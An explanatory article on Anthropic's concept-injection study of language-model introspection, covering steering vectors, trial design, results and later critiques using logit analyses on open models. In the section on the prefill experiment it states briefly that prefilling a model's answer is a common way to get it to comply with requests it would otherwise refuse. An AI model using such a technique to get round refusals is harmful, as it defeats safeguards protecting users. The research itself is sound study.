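# Anthropic's 2025 concept-injection study of introspection in language models, and its caveats

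## What did the study ask, and how does concept injection work?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, will describe their own thinking when asked. It is hard to know whether these descriptions are accurate, because models learn to write from human text, which is full of people describing their thoughts. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of the creative process behind it. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and under revision it claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times". Gemini cannot read a poem aloud before it answers, and Comșa and Shanahan concluded that the account most likely mimicked what human writers say about their work.

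Most self-reports contain no such giveaway. A plausible report that does not depend on the internal state it describes is a confabulation, even if it happens to be true. Follow-up questions do not help much, since the answers come from the same model with the same training. Checking a report requires another way of knowing the internal state.

Jack Lindsey, a neuroscientist on Anthropic's interpretability team, put a known state into a model and then asked the model about it. Lindsey published the study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, on 29 October 2025 on Transformer Circuits, a site for research on the inner workings of language models. A version on the preprint server arXiv, Lindsey (2026), followed in January. Lindsey tested whether a model can, at least sometimes, report an internal state correctly because it is in that state. The two best models did so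 in about 20% of trials.

A later experiment has the same logic in a simpler form. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. They could find "soccer" in the model's internal activity before the answer "soccer" came out, but that was only a correlation, because the pattern might merely record a choice that some other part of the network had made. So they removed the soccer pattern and put an equally strong rugby pattern in its place. Claude then named rugby. The report followed the edit, so it depended on the internal state. (The researchers also ran a form of Lindsey's test, with the concept of lightning.)

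### Activations, layers and steering

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, does further computation at each token separately. Both parts read the vector at a token's position and add their result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, it has 1,600 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

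Layers communicate by adding vectors to the residual stream, so a researcher can add one too. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 20, layer 21 processes the sum as though the earlier layers had produced it. This is useful only if the vector corresponds to a concept the model represents. Models represent many concepts as directions in activation space, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the known cases. Pushing the activations along such a direction changes how strongly the concept shows up in the output.

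Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", recorded the activations, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. Then they gave the model the opening "I hate you because". Without intervention, it continued with an insult. When they added the difference vector to the model's activations, without changing the prompt or the weights, it continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

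This technique is called activation steering. Turner and colleagues used it to try to control what a model writes. In concept injection, Lindsey used it to create a fact about the model's internal state that the experimenter knows but that appears nowhere in the conversation.

### Making a concept vector and adding it

Some of Lindsey's first examples came from hand-picked pairs of prompts. Subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters, for instance, gives an "all caps" vector. For the systematic trials Lindsey needed a recipe that works the same way for any word. It starts with the request "Tell me about {word}." and records the residual stream at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. At that point the activations reflect the word, but also a good deal that has nothing to do with it, such as the fact that a human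 has asked for information and that an answer is due. Lindsey therefore recorded the same position for 100 baseline words (desks, gondolas, vinegar, justice and so on) and subtracted their average. For bread:

v = h("bread") − mean of h over the 100 baseline words

Here h is the residual-stream vector at the chosen layer, and v is the concept vector. The behavioural evidence that v represents bread is that adding enough of it makes the model's answers drift towards bread. But the recording was made when the model was about to talk about bread, so v may well encode a tendency to say the word as well as the concept. This possibility affects how the results can be interpreted.

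To inject the concept, Lindsey added the vector at a single layer:

h′ = h + αv

Lindsey describes this step in words, and *PERSONA* (2026), a paper on steering a model's personality, writes the same operation as a formula in which the factor α is the injection strength. At α = 1 the model receives the difference as recorded, and at α = 8 it receives eight times as much. Lindsey always injected a vector at the same layer it was recorded from, and tried layers at roughly even intervals from the bottom of the model to the top. A good result at one layer could therefore mean that the layer represents the concept well or that the layers above it use the injected vector well, and the design does not separate these two causes.

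The injection begins at the line break just before "Trial 1" and continues through every token of the model's answer. The concept is therefore present while the model processes the question and writes its answer, but not while it processes the earlier explanation of the experiment.

### The prompt and the trials

In the prompt, a user who claims to be an interpretability researcher tells the model that they can access its internals, have found patterns in its activity that correspond to concepts, and can inject these patterns, or "thoughts", into its mind. The user says they will do this on half of the trials and use the other half as controls. The assistant gives a scripted reply, "Ok." The user then begins the trial by asking "Do you detect an injected thought?" and asks what the thought is about, if there is one.

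This explanation helps the model understand a question that would otherwise be baffling, but it also gives the model words to use in its answer. When a model says that a thought feels artificial or out of place, it may be elaborating on the prompt, and Lindsey treats such descriptions as possible embellishment. The control trials use the same prompt with nothing injected. Without them, a "yes" would be weak evidence, because a model that always said yes would appear to detect every injection.

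The main experiment used 50 words, such as dust, trumpets and milk. For each combination of model, layer and strength (1, 2, 4 or 8), Lindsey ran 50 trials, drew the concept for each trial at random, and let the model write 100 tokens. With 50 trials, a success rate of 20% has a standard error of between five and six percentage points, so small differences between two models or two layers mean little. Lindsey counted successes in answers sampled at temperature 1, which keeps the usual randomness in choosing each token. The transcripts in the paper's figures come from temperature 0, at which the model always picks the most likely token.

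Lindsey tested nine production models: Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7, the newer Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 3 and Haiku 3. He also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant. A helpful-only variant shares its base model with a production model, but its post-training aims to prevent refusals. Comparing the variants helps distinguish a model that has learned to avoid talking about its inner life from one that cannot detect anything, since both would answer "no" to the question. Lindsey also ran some base models on the task.

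### Scoring an answer

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. (It is also one of the nine models under test.) A trial counts as a success only if the answer meets four conditions:

- The model answers yes, it detects an injected thought.
- It names the injected concept, or something closely related.
- It claims the detection before it mentions the concept.
- The answer is coherent.

The judge is instructed to fail an answer if its first word is the concept, or if the model talks about the injected thought before reporting that it noticed one. In one case, with "amphitheaters" injected at a later layer, Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", stopped, and changed its answer to yes. By then it could read the odd word in its own text. The coherence condition excludes garbled text, answers that miss the question,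 invented context, and any answer in which the model denies having thoughts or being able to introspect. The score therefore depends on how readily a model talks in these terms as well as on its ability to detect anything.

In one of the paper's transcripts, Lindsey injected "constellations" into Opus 4.1 at strength 2, and the response meets every criterion. It opens with "Yes, I detect an injected thought!", which meets the first. The next sentence mentions "a sudden awareness of constellations", so the model named the right concept, and it did so after claiming to detect a thought. The rest is coherent. The model mentions Orion and the Big Dipper and remarks that nothing in the conversation would have led it to think about star patterns. Those details don't affect the score, and the experiment provides no way to check whether Orion in particular had any counterpart in the activations.

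### Four criteria for introspective awareness

These rules are based on Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness. A model shows it if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria. The first is accuracy, meaning that the description must be true. Models often fail this criterion, for instance by claiming knowledge they lack. The second is grounding, meaning that the description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may say so only because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

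The third criterion, internality, requires that the causal path from a state to the model's description of it stay inside the model, rather than run through text it has already written. A heavily steered model may keep returning to one topic and infer from its own output that something is wrong, but this doesn't meet the criterion because any reader of the transcript could infer the same thing.

Lindsey motivates the fourth criterion with a thought experiment. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", as it naturally would, and the stimulation then makes the next word "love". The resulting sentence is accurate, depends on the stimulation, and does not rely on anything the model wrote earlier. But the model did not recognize its state until it finished the sentence. Lindsey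 therefore also requires a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model must internally represent the fact that it has a thought about love, as distinct from the thought itself, and the report must come from that representation.

The design tests the first three criteria fairly directly. Lindsey knows which concept was injected, so he can check accuracy by comparing it with the concept the model names. Injection and control trials differ only in the added vector, which helps test grounding, and the rule about order helps test internality. The evidence for the fourth criterion is indirect, and Lindsey states that the paper does not demonstrate metacognitive representations. A tendency to say "love" can complete the sentence "I am thinking about", but it does not by itself answer a question about whether anything unusual is present. Lindsey reasons that if a model answers "no" on control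 trials and "yes" under injection, something in it must have detected the injection and turned that into a "yes". The model may detect only that some thought does not fit the context. The inference also assumes that injection has no simpler way of turning a "no" into a "yes", an assumption critics soon questioned.

### Detection and identification

In a successful answer, the model says that something was injected (detection) and correctly names the concept (identification). Lindsey finds detection more interesting. Steering a model towards bread makes it talk about bread anyway, so it is unsurprising that the model talks about bread once it has said that it notices a thought. But the bread vector does not seem to have anything to do with the idea of an injection. To answer yes, the model has to compute something further about its own activations, namely whether they fit the rest of the context.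 VentureBeat quoted Lindsey as calling this "one step of meta".

The scoring rules require both detection and identification, so an answer that says yes but names the wrong word counts as a failure, even though the model may have detected the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up on openly available models from the Anthropic Fellows Program, measures the two separately. Its detection rate, P(detect | injection), is the share of injection trials in which the model claims to sense something. This rate is meaningful only if it exceeds the false positive rate, P(detect | no injection). The share of injection trials in which the model both claims detection and names the right word, P(detect and identify | injection), is closest to Lindsey's measure. To isolate identification, the researchers started the answer with "The thought is about" and let the model finish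 the sentence. A model can do well on this test without having detected anything, much as in the case of "love".

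## What did the experiments find, and what limits did the author state?

Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting Lindsey found, which was a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and an injection strength of 2. A strength of 4 worked about as well. In 100 control trials with no injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

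Both figures come from small samples. For 10 successes in 50 trials, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%, and zero false positives in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. These ranges are calculated from the paper's counts and do not appear in the paper. Reporting the best setting can also inflate the success rate. If five settings each had a true success rate of 15%, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one would reach 10 successes in 50 trials by luck. Such luck probably explains little of the result, because a reworded prompt gave a detection rate of 18% in another 50 trials.

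Success depends heavily on the layer where the concept is injected, and in Opus 4.1 it peaks sharply at one layer. If the concept is injected at a later layer, it may still appear in the answer, but the model either does not recognize it as an injected thought or does so only after mentioning it. Most of the other models also peak in their second half, though not always as sharply.

### Which injections the model notices

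Lindsey then kept the layer and strength fixed and tried 50 words from each of five categories: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 had some success in every category and did best with abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition". The examples near the start of the paper, including "all caps", are also abstract. Lindsey describes them as cherry-picked, meaning that he chose their prompts and injection strengths by hand.

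Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection even when the vector did not represent a concept. When Lindsey injected random vectors as long as a concept vector at strength 8, the model reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. It never did so with shorter random vectors. Comparing this 9% with the 20% figure for concept vectors understates the difference, because the 20% counts only trials where the model also named the concept, and a random vector has no correct name. So the model does not respond equally to all injected vectors of the same length.

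Negated concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, although it is unclear what the opposite of a concept vector would mean. With random and negated vectors, the model named words such as "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness", in no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made these names up but thinks the detection may still be genuine, which would mean the model can sometimes detect an injected vector without being able to identify it.

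In all these trials the prompt had explained what an injection is. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1, without that explanation, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" It said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one. But only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested any awareness of the concept. One, with "amphitheaters" injected, described "architectural spaces layered within my processing", and the other, with "memories" injected, described different textures of remembering. Lindsey interprets this as a weak form of an ability that the explanation strengthens. Two answers are weak evidence for this, and the increase in yes answers could have other causes.

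When he instead asked "What are you thinking about?" or "What's going on in your mind?", Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept much more often than the other models. These questions are an easier test, because a model can pass just by being more likely to say the word.

### How the model fails

Even at the best setting, about four in five trials failed. In the simplest failures, the model answers as it does on control trials, beginning "I don't detect any injected thought". This is typical at low injection strengths, where the concept may be too weak to notice. But the model also missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others, which Lindsey takes as a sign of a more genuine failure of introspection.

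The model sometimes denies an injection even though the concept visibly affects its answer. When "ocean" was injected, it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey allows that the model may have detected the concept while something else, such as an impulse to refuse, masked the report, but the transcript alone cannot show whether this happened.

When a concept is injected at later layers, the model sometimes reports detecting it only after starting to talk about it, as in the "amphitheaters" answer, which changed from no to yes partway through.

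High injection strengths cause what Lindsey calls "brain damage". The injected concept dominates the response, and the model may lose track of the question or of what it is. With "vegetables" injected, it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". With "dust", it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. At still higher strengths, the output is often garbled.

The range of injection strengths that works differs from concept to concept, so a test at one fixed strength will miss some concepts that the model could have reported at another strength. This lowers the measured rate, while choosing the best overall setting raises it.

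### Telling an injected thought from text

Concept vectors come from activations that a text produced, so injecting "bread" might work by making the model behave as though it had read the word "bread". The second experiment tests this. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injected an unrelated concept over its tokens. In one version he asked the model what word it thought about when it read the line, and in the other he asked it to repeat the line.

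Claude Sonnet 4 scored the first task by picking the word closest to the model's answer from a list of ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The second task required the model to give the exact sentence. Across 50 pairs of sentences and concepts, every model performed well above chance on both tasks. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and Opus 4.1 did so at the same layer as in the main experiment.

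The injected concept thus does not simply overwrite the text. This is weaker evidence of introspection than the main result, since the first task again needs no more than an urge to say the word. Lindsey finds the result unsurprising, because earlier research had already found representations in the middle and late layers that are more abstract than the input. He finds it notable that the model retrieves one kind of information when asked for a "thought" and the other when asked to repeat the line. The ability is also fragile, as the Opus models did substantially worse without the words "Answer immediately" in the prompt. Lindsey regards the experiment as proof that the ability exists, but does not claim that it is general.

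### Disowning a word the model did not choose

Users can sometimes write the beginning of Claude's answer. This is called prefilling, and it is a common way to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. It is therefore useful for a model to distinguish its own words from prefilled ones.

In the third experiment, Lindsey again asked the model what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but he filled in the answer himself with a random word such as "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Normally the model said it was an accident. Lindsey then ran the same conversation with the "bread" vector injected over the sentence the model had been asked to read. This time Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional. It gave a bizarre explanation of why bread had come to mind, then retreated from that explanation.

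The text was identical in both cases, so the model must have based its verdict partly on activations from before the answer. Lindsey thinks the model compares the word with what it had been about to say. The vectors suit this test because they may encode a tendency to say the word.

Three controls support the interpretation:

- Injecting a different, randomly chosen concept did not have the same effect, so a disturbance alone is not enough.
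- Injecting the matching concept after the prefilled word, over the follow-up question, did not have the effect either.
- Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure that the injection had not simply replaced what it read.

The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but many other models showed it to some degree. The scoring captures only the model's first reaction. Sonnet 4 judged at most 20 tokens of each answer, and an answer that claimed the word and later retracted the claim still counted as accepting it.

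In this experiment, injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. Injection at the layer that worked best in the first two experiments had no useful effect, and Lindsey infers that the model uses different mechanisms to report a thought and to check whether a word was its own.

Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* relates this kind of ability to an argument by Janus, a pseudonymous alignment researcher. Information in a transformer moves across tokens as well as up through the layers, so in theory a model can access its own earlier states. The prefill experiment is the study's clearest case of a model using such access, but it also shows how limited the resulting self-knowledge can be. The claim "I meant to say that" depended on an internal state, but the model confabulated its reason for the claim.

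### Thinking about aquariums on request

The fourth experiment asks whether models can control their internal states, and it involves neither an injection nor a self-report. Lindsey told the model to write a given sentence and to "think about aquariums" while doing so, or else not to think about them. The sentence had nothing to do with aquariums. At each of its tokens he measured how closely the activations h pointed in the direction of the aquarium vector v:

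cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

This cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. As a baseline, he also computed it for unrelated words.

All models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In most models, the representation stayed above the baseline even with the "don't think" instruction. Promising a reward for thinking about the word, or threatening a punishment, worked much like the direct instructions. Positive and negative statements that merely mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference or none.

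In Opus 4.1, the representation faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the text. In the Claude 3 models, it was still present at the final layer, and Lindsey compares this to a motor impulse. He notes that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness.

Later work at Anthropic suggests that the control is more modest. The soccer and rugby experiment comes from a paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, on which Lindsey was the supervising author. They tested newer models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, with a different measure, the "Jacobian lens". For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in activation space that on average makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. The researchers then checked whether the target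 word ranked first anywhere while the model copied an unrelated sentence.

In two of their three tasks, mentioning a concept in the prompt strengthened the model's representation of it almost as much as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept left the representation about as strong as a mention did, while calling the concept irrelevant to the task made it much weaker. The mention alone may therefore explain why Lindsey's models still represented aquariums after being told "don't think about aquariums". The models have some control over these representations, but it depends on how the request is phrased.

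### Do more capable models introspect better?

Lindsey observes that Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, show the greatest introspective awareness, and suggests that general improvements in intelligence help. In the main experiment, the evidence for this comes from only those two models, which are successive versions of the same one. Among the other seven, performance does not correlate strongly with capability. The fourth experiment does not follow the trend either, since the older and less capable models typically show the larger gap between "think" and "don't think".

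Post-training also complicates the comparison between models. Some older production models are reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their helpful-only variants do better. The helpful-only variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 all had success rates significantly above their false positive rates. Other helpful-only models reported injections on many control trials, where nothing had been injected. In these false reports, the Opus 4 variant most often named "apple" or "elephant".

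Lindsey scored each model by subtracting its false positive rate from its success rate. No base model scored above zero, and base models generally had fairly high false positive rates. Post-training therefore seems important for the result, perhaps partly because it teaches the model when to answer no. It is unclear whether the differences among the finished assistants come from pretraining, post-training or both.

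Lindsey ran his experiments before the release of Sonnet 4.5, so the obvious check would be to repeat them on later models. Anthropic does not appear to have published a repeat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, lists no concept-injection test, though it does include interviews about the model's own situation. The concern Mythos 5.1 raised most often in the welfare assessment was whether its self-reports are valid, since training may have taught it to answer positively.

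The closest later result comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who ran a variant of the test, by default on Sonnet 4.5. They wrote into the model's answer that it had detected a thought, and let the model name the thought. The model named the injected concept in most trials across 100 concepts, whereas its most likely guess without an injection was "elephant". This result isn't comparable to the 20% figure, because the model no longer had to decide whether a concept had been injected.

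For identification, though, the variant has one advantage over the original. The researchers injected the concept only while the model read the user's message, so the injection wasn't constantly pushing the model towards the word as it answered. When they injected "lightning", the word did not appear until the model had to name the thought.

They also split each concept vector made with Lindsey's method into a combination of a few Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance across concepts and layers, but it produced a correct report almost as often as a pure lens direction did. The remainder rarely produced one, even at several times the strength. Most of what Lindsey injected may therefore have done little to help the model name the concept. This experiment did not test whether the same small part is also responsible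 for detection.

### The limits Lindsey states

Lindsey calls the abilities highly unreliable and says that failures remain the norm. He also cautions that the mechanisms behind the successes could be shallow and narrowly specialized. He thinks the most ordinary explanation is a collection of separate circuits, each serving one narrow purpose, some of which borrow from processes unrelated to introspection. The study provides no evidence of a general system that tracks the model's thoughts and can answer any question about them. Because models never encounter concept injection in training, whatever detects it must have developed for some other purpose.

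When the model correctly detects and names an injected concept, the experiment verifies only the detection and the name. The rest of the model's description is unverified, and in some examples it is dramatic. With vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation", the model claimed to have emotional responses to the injection. Lindsey leaves open whether such claims correspond to anything inside the model.

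The setting is also unnatural, since nobody injects concepts into a model during training or ordinary use. It is unclear how the results carry over to normal conversations. The 20% figure is not an estimate of how often Claude is right about itself in everyday use, which could be higher or lower and would probably depend on the question.

Lindsey also used only one or a few prompts per experiment, and the effect of removing "Answer immediately" shows how much the wording can matter. The concept vectors may carry meanings for the model besides the intended one, so a model could describe its state correctly and still fail because its answer does not match the experimenter's label. Lindsey suggests repeating the experiments with vectors made in several ways. The Claude models also differ from one another in many respects, so the study does not establish what causes the differences in their scores.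 He proposes training models directly on introspective tasks, which might remove some of the differences that are due to post-training alone.

### What the paper says about consciousness

Lindsey does not try to determine whether AI systems have subjective experience or human-like self-awareness, and he advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from the results. Their significance for consciousness depends on which theory of it is right. Higher-order thought theories hold that a being is conscious of a state only if it also represents itself as being in that state, though this may not be sufficient. Demonstrating such metacognitive representations would bear directly on these theories, but the study offers only indirect evidence for them. Theories that tie consciousness to a biological substrate could treat introspection in a language model as irrelevant. For others,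 such as global workspace theory, the significance of the results would depend on the underlying mechanism.

The paper also distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, or raw subjective experience, from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and deliberate decisions. Lindsey writes that one could arguably take the results as evidence for a form of access consciousness in language models, but they are not direct evidence about phenomenal consciousness. Anthropic took a similar position when it presented the workspace findings in July 2026, saying that they do not show whether Claude feels anything.

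## Does a "yes" show that the model noticed the injection?

Claude answers "no" on control trials and sometimes "yes" under injection, and Lindsey infers from this that it sometimes detects the injection. This inference fails if injection can turn a "no" into a "yes" without the model noticing it. For instance, adding a large vector to the residual stream might push a model towards "yes" whatever the question is. Requiring the model to name the concept as well does little to rule this out, because the vector could also steer the model to name the concept without noticing the injection.

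### Twenty questions whose answer is no

Lindsey tested for this by injecting the same concept vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Half were factual, such as "Do most spiders have six legs?", and half were about the model, such as "Are you able to make phone calls?" The rate of yes answers did not rise. The answers became incoherent at high injection strengths, but not at strength 2, which was used for the main result.

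Godet objects in *Introspection or confusion?*, a blog post about small open models, that answer rates can hide a bias. Godet looks instead at the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No", called logits, and takes the difference:

d = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

If "Yes" and "No" are the only candidates and the model samples at temperature 1, the probability of a yes is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". A small change in d shifts this probability noticeably when d is near zero, but hardly at all when d is far below zero.

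In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) measured d for the detection question in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Injection raised it by 3.19, from −3.96 to −0.77, which took the probability of a yes from 2% to 32%. If a control question such as "Is Australia larger than Asia?" started at −10, the same shift would raise it to −6.81, where the probability of a yes is only about 0.1%. In 50 trials, there would be roughly a 5% chance of seeing even one yes. Someone counting answers would conclude that injection affects only the detection question, even though it shifted d equally for both.

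Godet also complained that Anthropic listed its control questions without showing the results. The January 2026 version of Lindsey's paper shows them in a figure, but as answer rates, not logits. The flat rate is still some evidence against a large shift toward "yes" across all questions. Such a shift should show up first on the questions Claude is less certain about, and Claude is presumably less certain about "Do you get tired?" than about the size of Australia. The strength of this evidence depends on how firmly Claude answers "no" to each question without an injection, which Lindsey does not report.

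### Tests on small open models

Godet gave a short version of the test to a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and allowed only "Yes" or "No". Without an injection, it always said no. With an "all caps" vector added at the last token, it sometimes said yes, but it also sometimes said yes when asked whether it believed that 1+1=3. The logit differences between "Yes" and "No" for the two questions rose together as the injection got stronger, and they followed the same pattern from layer to layer. At a strength of about 6, the model said yes to the question about injected thoughts and no to the one about arithmetic. The injection could produce this result without introspection, by raising both logit differences from different starting points.

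Godet attributes the effect to confusion. The logit difference averages around zero across all sorts of questions, so a disturbance that scrambles the computation tends to pull a firm "no" back towards zero. The same effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Godet does not extend the conclusion to larger models, and a reader who tried the test on Google's Gemma 2 models got mixed results. When the reader injected "water", the logit difference for the control question shifted along with that for the detection question, but with "sandwich" it shifted less. Such gaps were more common in the 27-billion-parameter version.

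Hahami and colleagues changed their minds about Llama 3.1 8B between two versions of their paper. In the first, from December 2025, they ran Lindsey's prompt, got a 20% success rate at the best setting, the same as for Claude, and concluded that introspection is not exclusive to very large models. The average over all their settings was 3.3%. When the model had to choose between "I have injected a thought" and "I have not", it was right only 60% of the time at best, where guessing gives 50%.

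In the March 2026 version of their paper, Hahami and colleagues added factual control questions and measured logits. Injection shifted the logits by +3.19 on the detection question and by +3.22 on the controls. Across combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.999). They now conclude that a general shift in logits fully explains the model's apparent success at yes-or-no detection.

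They also devised two tests in which a bias toward answering "yes" would not help. In the first, the model read ten numbered sentences, and the researchers injected a concept over only one of them. They began the answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" and compared the model's scores for the ten possible numbers. Llama picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the second test, they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. The model reached 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

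Both results hold only for injections in the early layers, and accuracy falls to chance or below for later ones. Hahami and colleagues found that after an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention most to the injected sentence. The right number then emerged gradually over the next fifteen or so layers, while the disturbance faded. Late injections fail because they leave too few layers for this process. The researchers see no need for a specialized introspection circuit, since the same attention mechanisms process ordinary text.

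*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports the finding that small models can locate an injection. Its three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, found the injected position among ten more often than chance. When the researchers wrote the concept word at that position instead of injecting it, accuracy stayed low, so the models were not just picking out an odd word. But in these tests, the researchers told the models that there was an injection to find. The results therefore show that information about the injection affects the answer, but not whether a model would notice the injection unprompted.

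Small models also differ more than the Llama result suggests. In a comparison of 14 open models from five families, injection moved the answer to the detection question only 0.01 logits more than the answers to the factual controls on average, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16. Individual models varied widely, however. The detection answer moved 4.14 logits more than the controls in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 2.83 less in one with 32 billion. Whether the question named the injected concept or a very different one made no measurable difference to how far the models moved towards "yes". Injection also tended to weaken a confident "yes" to questions such as "Is the Earth round?", which fits Godet's idea of confusion better than a simple preference for "yes".

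That comparison left the injection on during the answer, so the vector could act directly on the scores for "Yes" and "No". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid this problem by injecting only during an earlier part of the conversation. A null result with the injection left on therefore does not show that a model would fail their test.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (July 2026) extended the location and strength tests to six models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. At their best settings, all but the smallest did well above chance, and larger models generally did better. The researchers then trained Llama models to name the injected sentence. The 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Its average on the strength test, for which it had no training, rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Although 52.2% is barely above the 50% expected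 from guessing, the researchers describe this rise as generalization. Some individual settings did reach 100%.

The fine-tuning paper calls the yes-or-no test fundamentally confounded in small models, but says the problem may not arise in much larger ones such as Claude Opus 4. That caution is reasonable, though the paper's evidence about Claude is Lindsey's control, which counts answers, so Godet's objection still applies.

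A broader test supports the same conclusion for small models. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. The models' reports separated real changes from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real trial scores higher than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is guessing. A simple classifier reading the activations of two of the models detected the intervention with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so those activations contained information that the models' answers did not reflect. One Qwen model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but reported lower confidence after a real change.

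In small open models, a "yes" is therefore poor evidence that the model noticed the injection. There is better evidence that these models can locate an injection or compare two of them, within a narrow range of layers.

### Tests on large open models

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, detection rates averaged over injection strengths were 54% for Qwen and 32% for Llama. Neither model reported an injection on control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the results are compatible with actual false positive rates of up to about 12% and 7%, respectively.

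Lederman and Mahowald also repeated the 20-question control, with 750 injection trials per question in each model. On nearly all questions that the models normally answered "no", they said yes in fewer than 3% of trials. The exceptions were "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" in Qwen, at 22.7%, and "Do snakes have eyelids?" in Llama, at 11.2%. Without an injection, Qwen said yes when asked whether it could remember earlier conversations and whether a household fire can destroy a diamond, but under injection it said yes only about half the time. The comparison is rough because Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection, but the results again look more like lost confidence than a pull towards "yes".

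Besides measuring answer rates, Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into word probabilities as though that layer were the last. On the control questions, injection left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at or below its normal level in most layers. On the detection question, the ratio rose far above normal, even in trials where the model ended up answering "no". This is the kind of difference Godet asked to see, although it comes from intermediate layers rather than the final scores. It makes it unlikely that injection simply shifts the answers to all questions in the same way in these two models.

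A bias towards "yes" could still be specific to this kind of prompt. Lindsey's control questions are short and direct, while the detection question follows an explanation of an unusual experiment with a 50% chance of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald kept that framing but changed the claim, for example by telling Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half the trials. Qwen said that it felt hands 29% of the time when a concept vector was injected at layer 30 and strength 6. At the same setting, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

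These rates were lower than the detection rates at the same layers, so some of the effect remains after subtracting the bias. Lederman and Mahowald also suggest that the model judges plausibility, since an experimenter can inject a concept but cannot give a language model hands. That could explain part of the difference without any detection, because a model that injection has made more likely to accept strange claims might accept the more plausible ones more often.

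The third-person control is more damaging. The researchers injected a concept into the model while it read a transcript of the experiment and judged whether another model had received an injection. It had no evidence about the other model, but at many injection layers it said yes about that model as often as about itself. A "yes" in the original test is therefore weak evidence of introspection at those layers.

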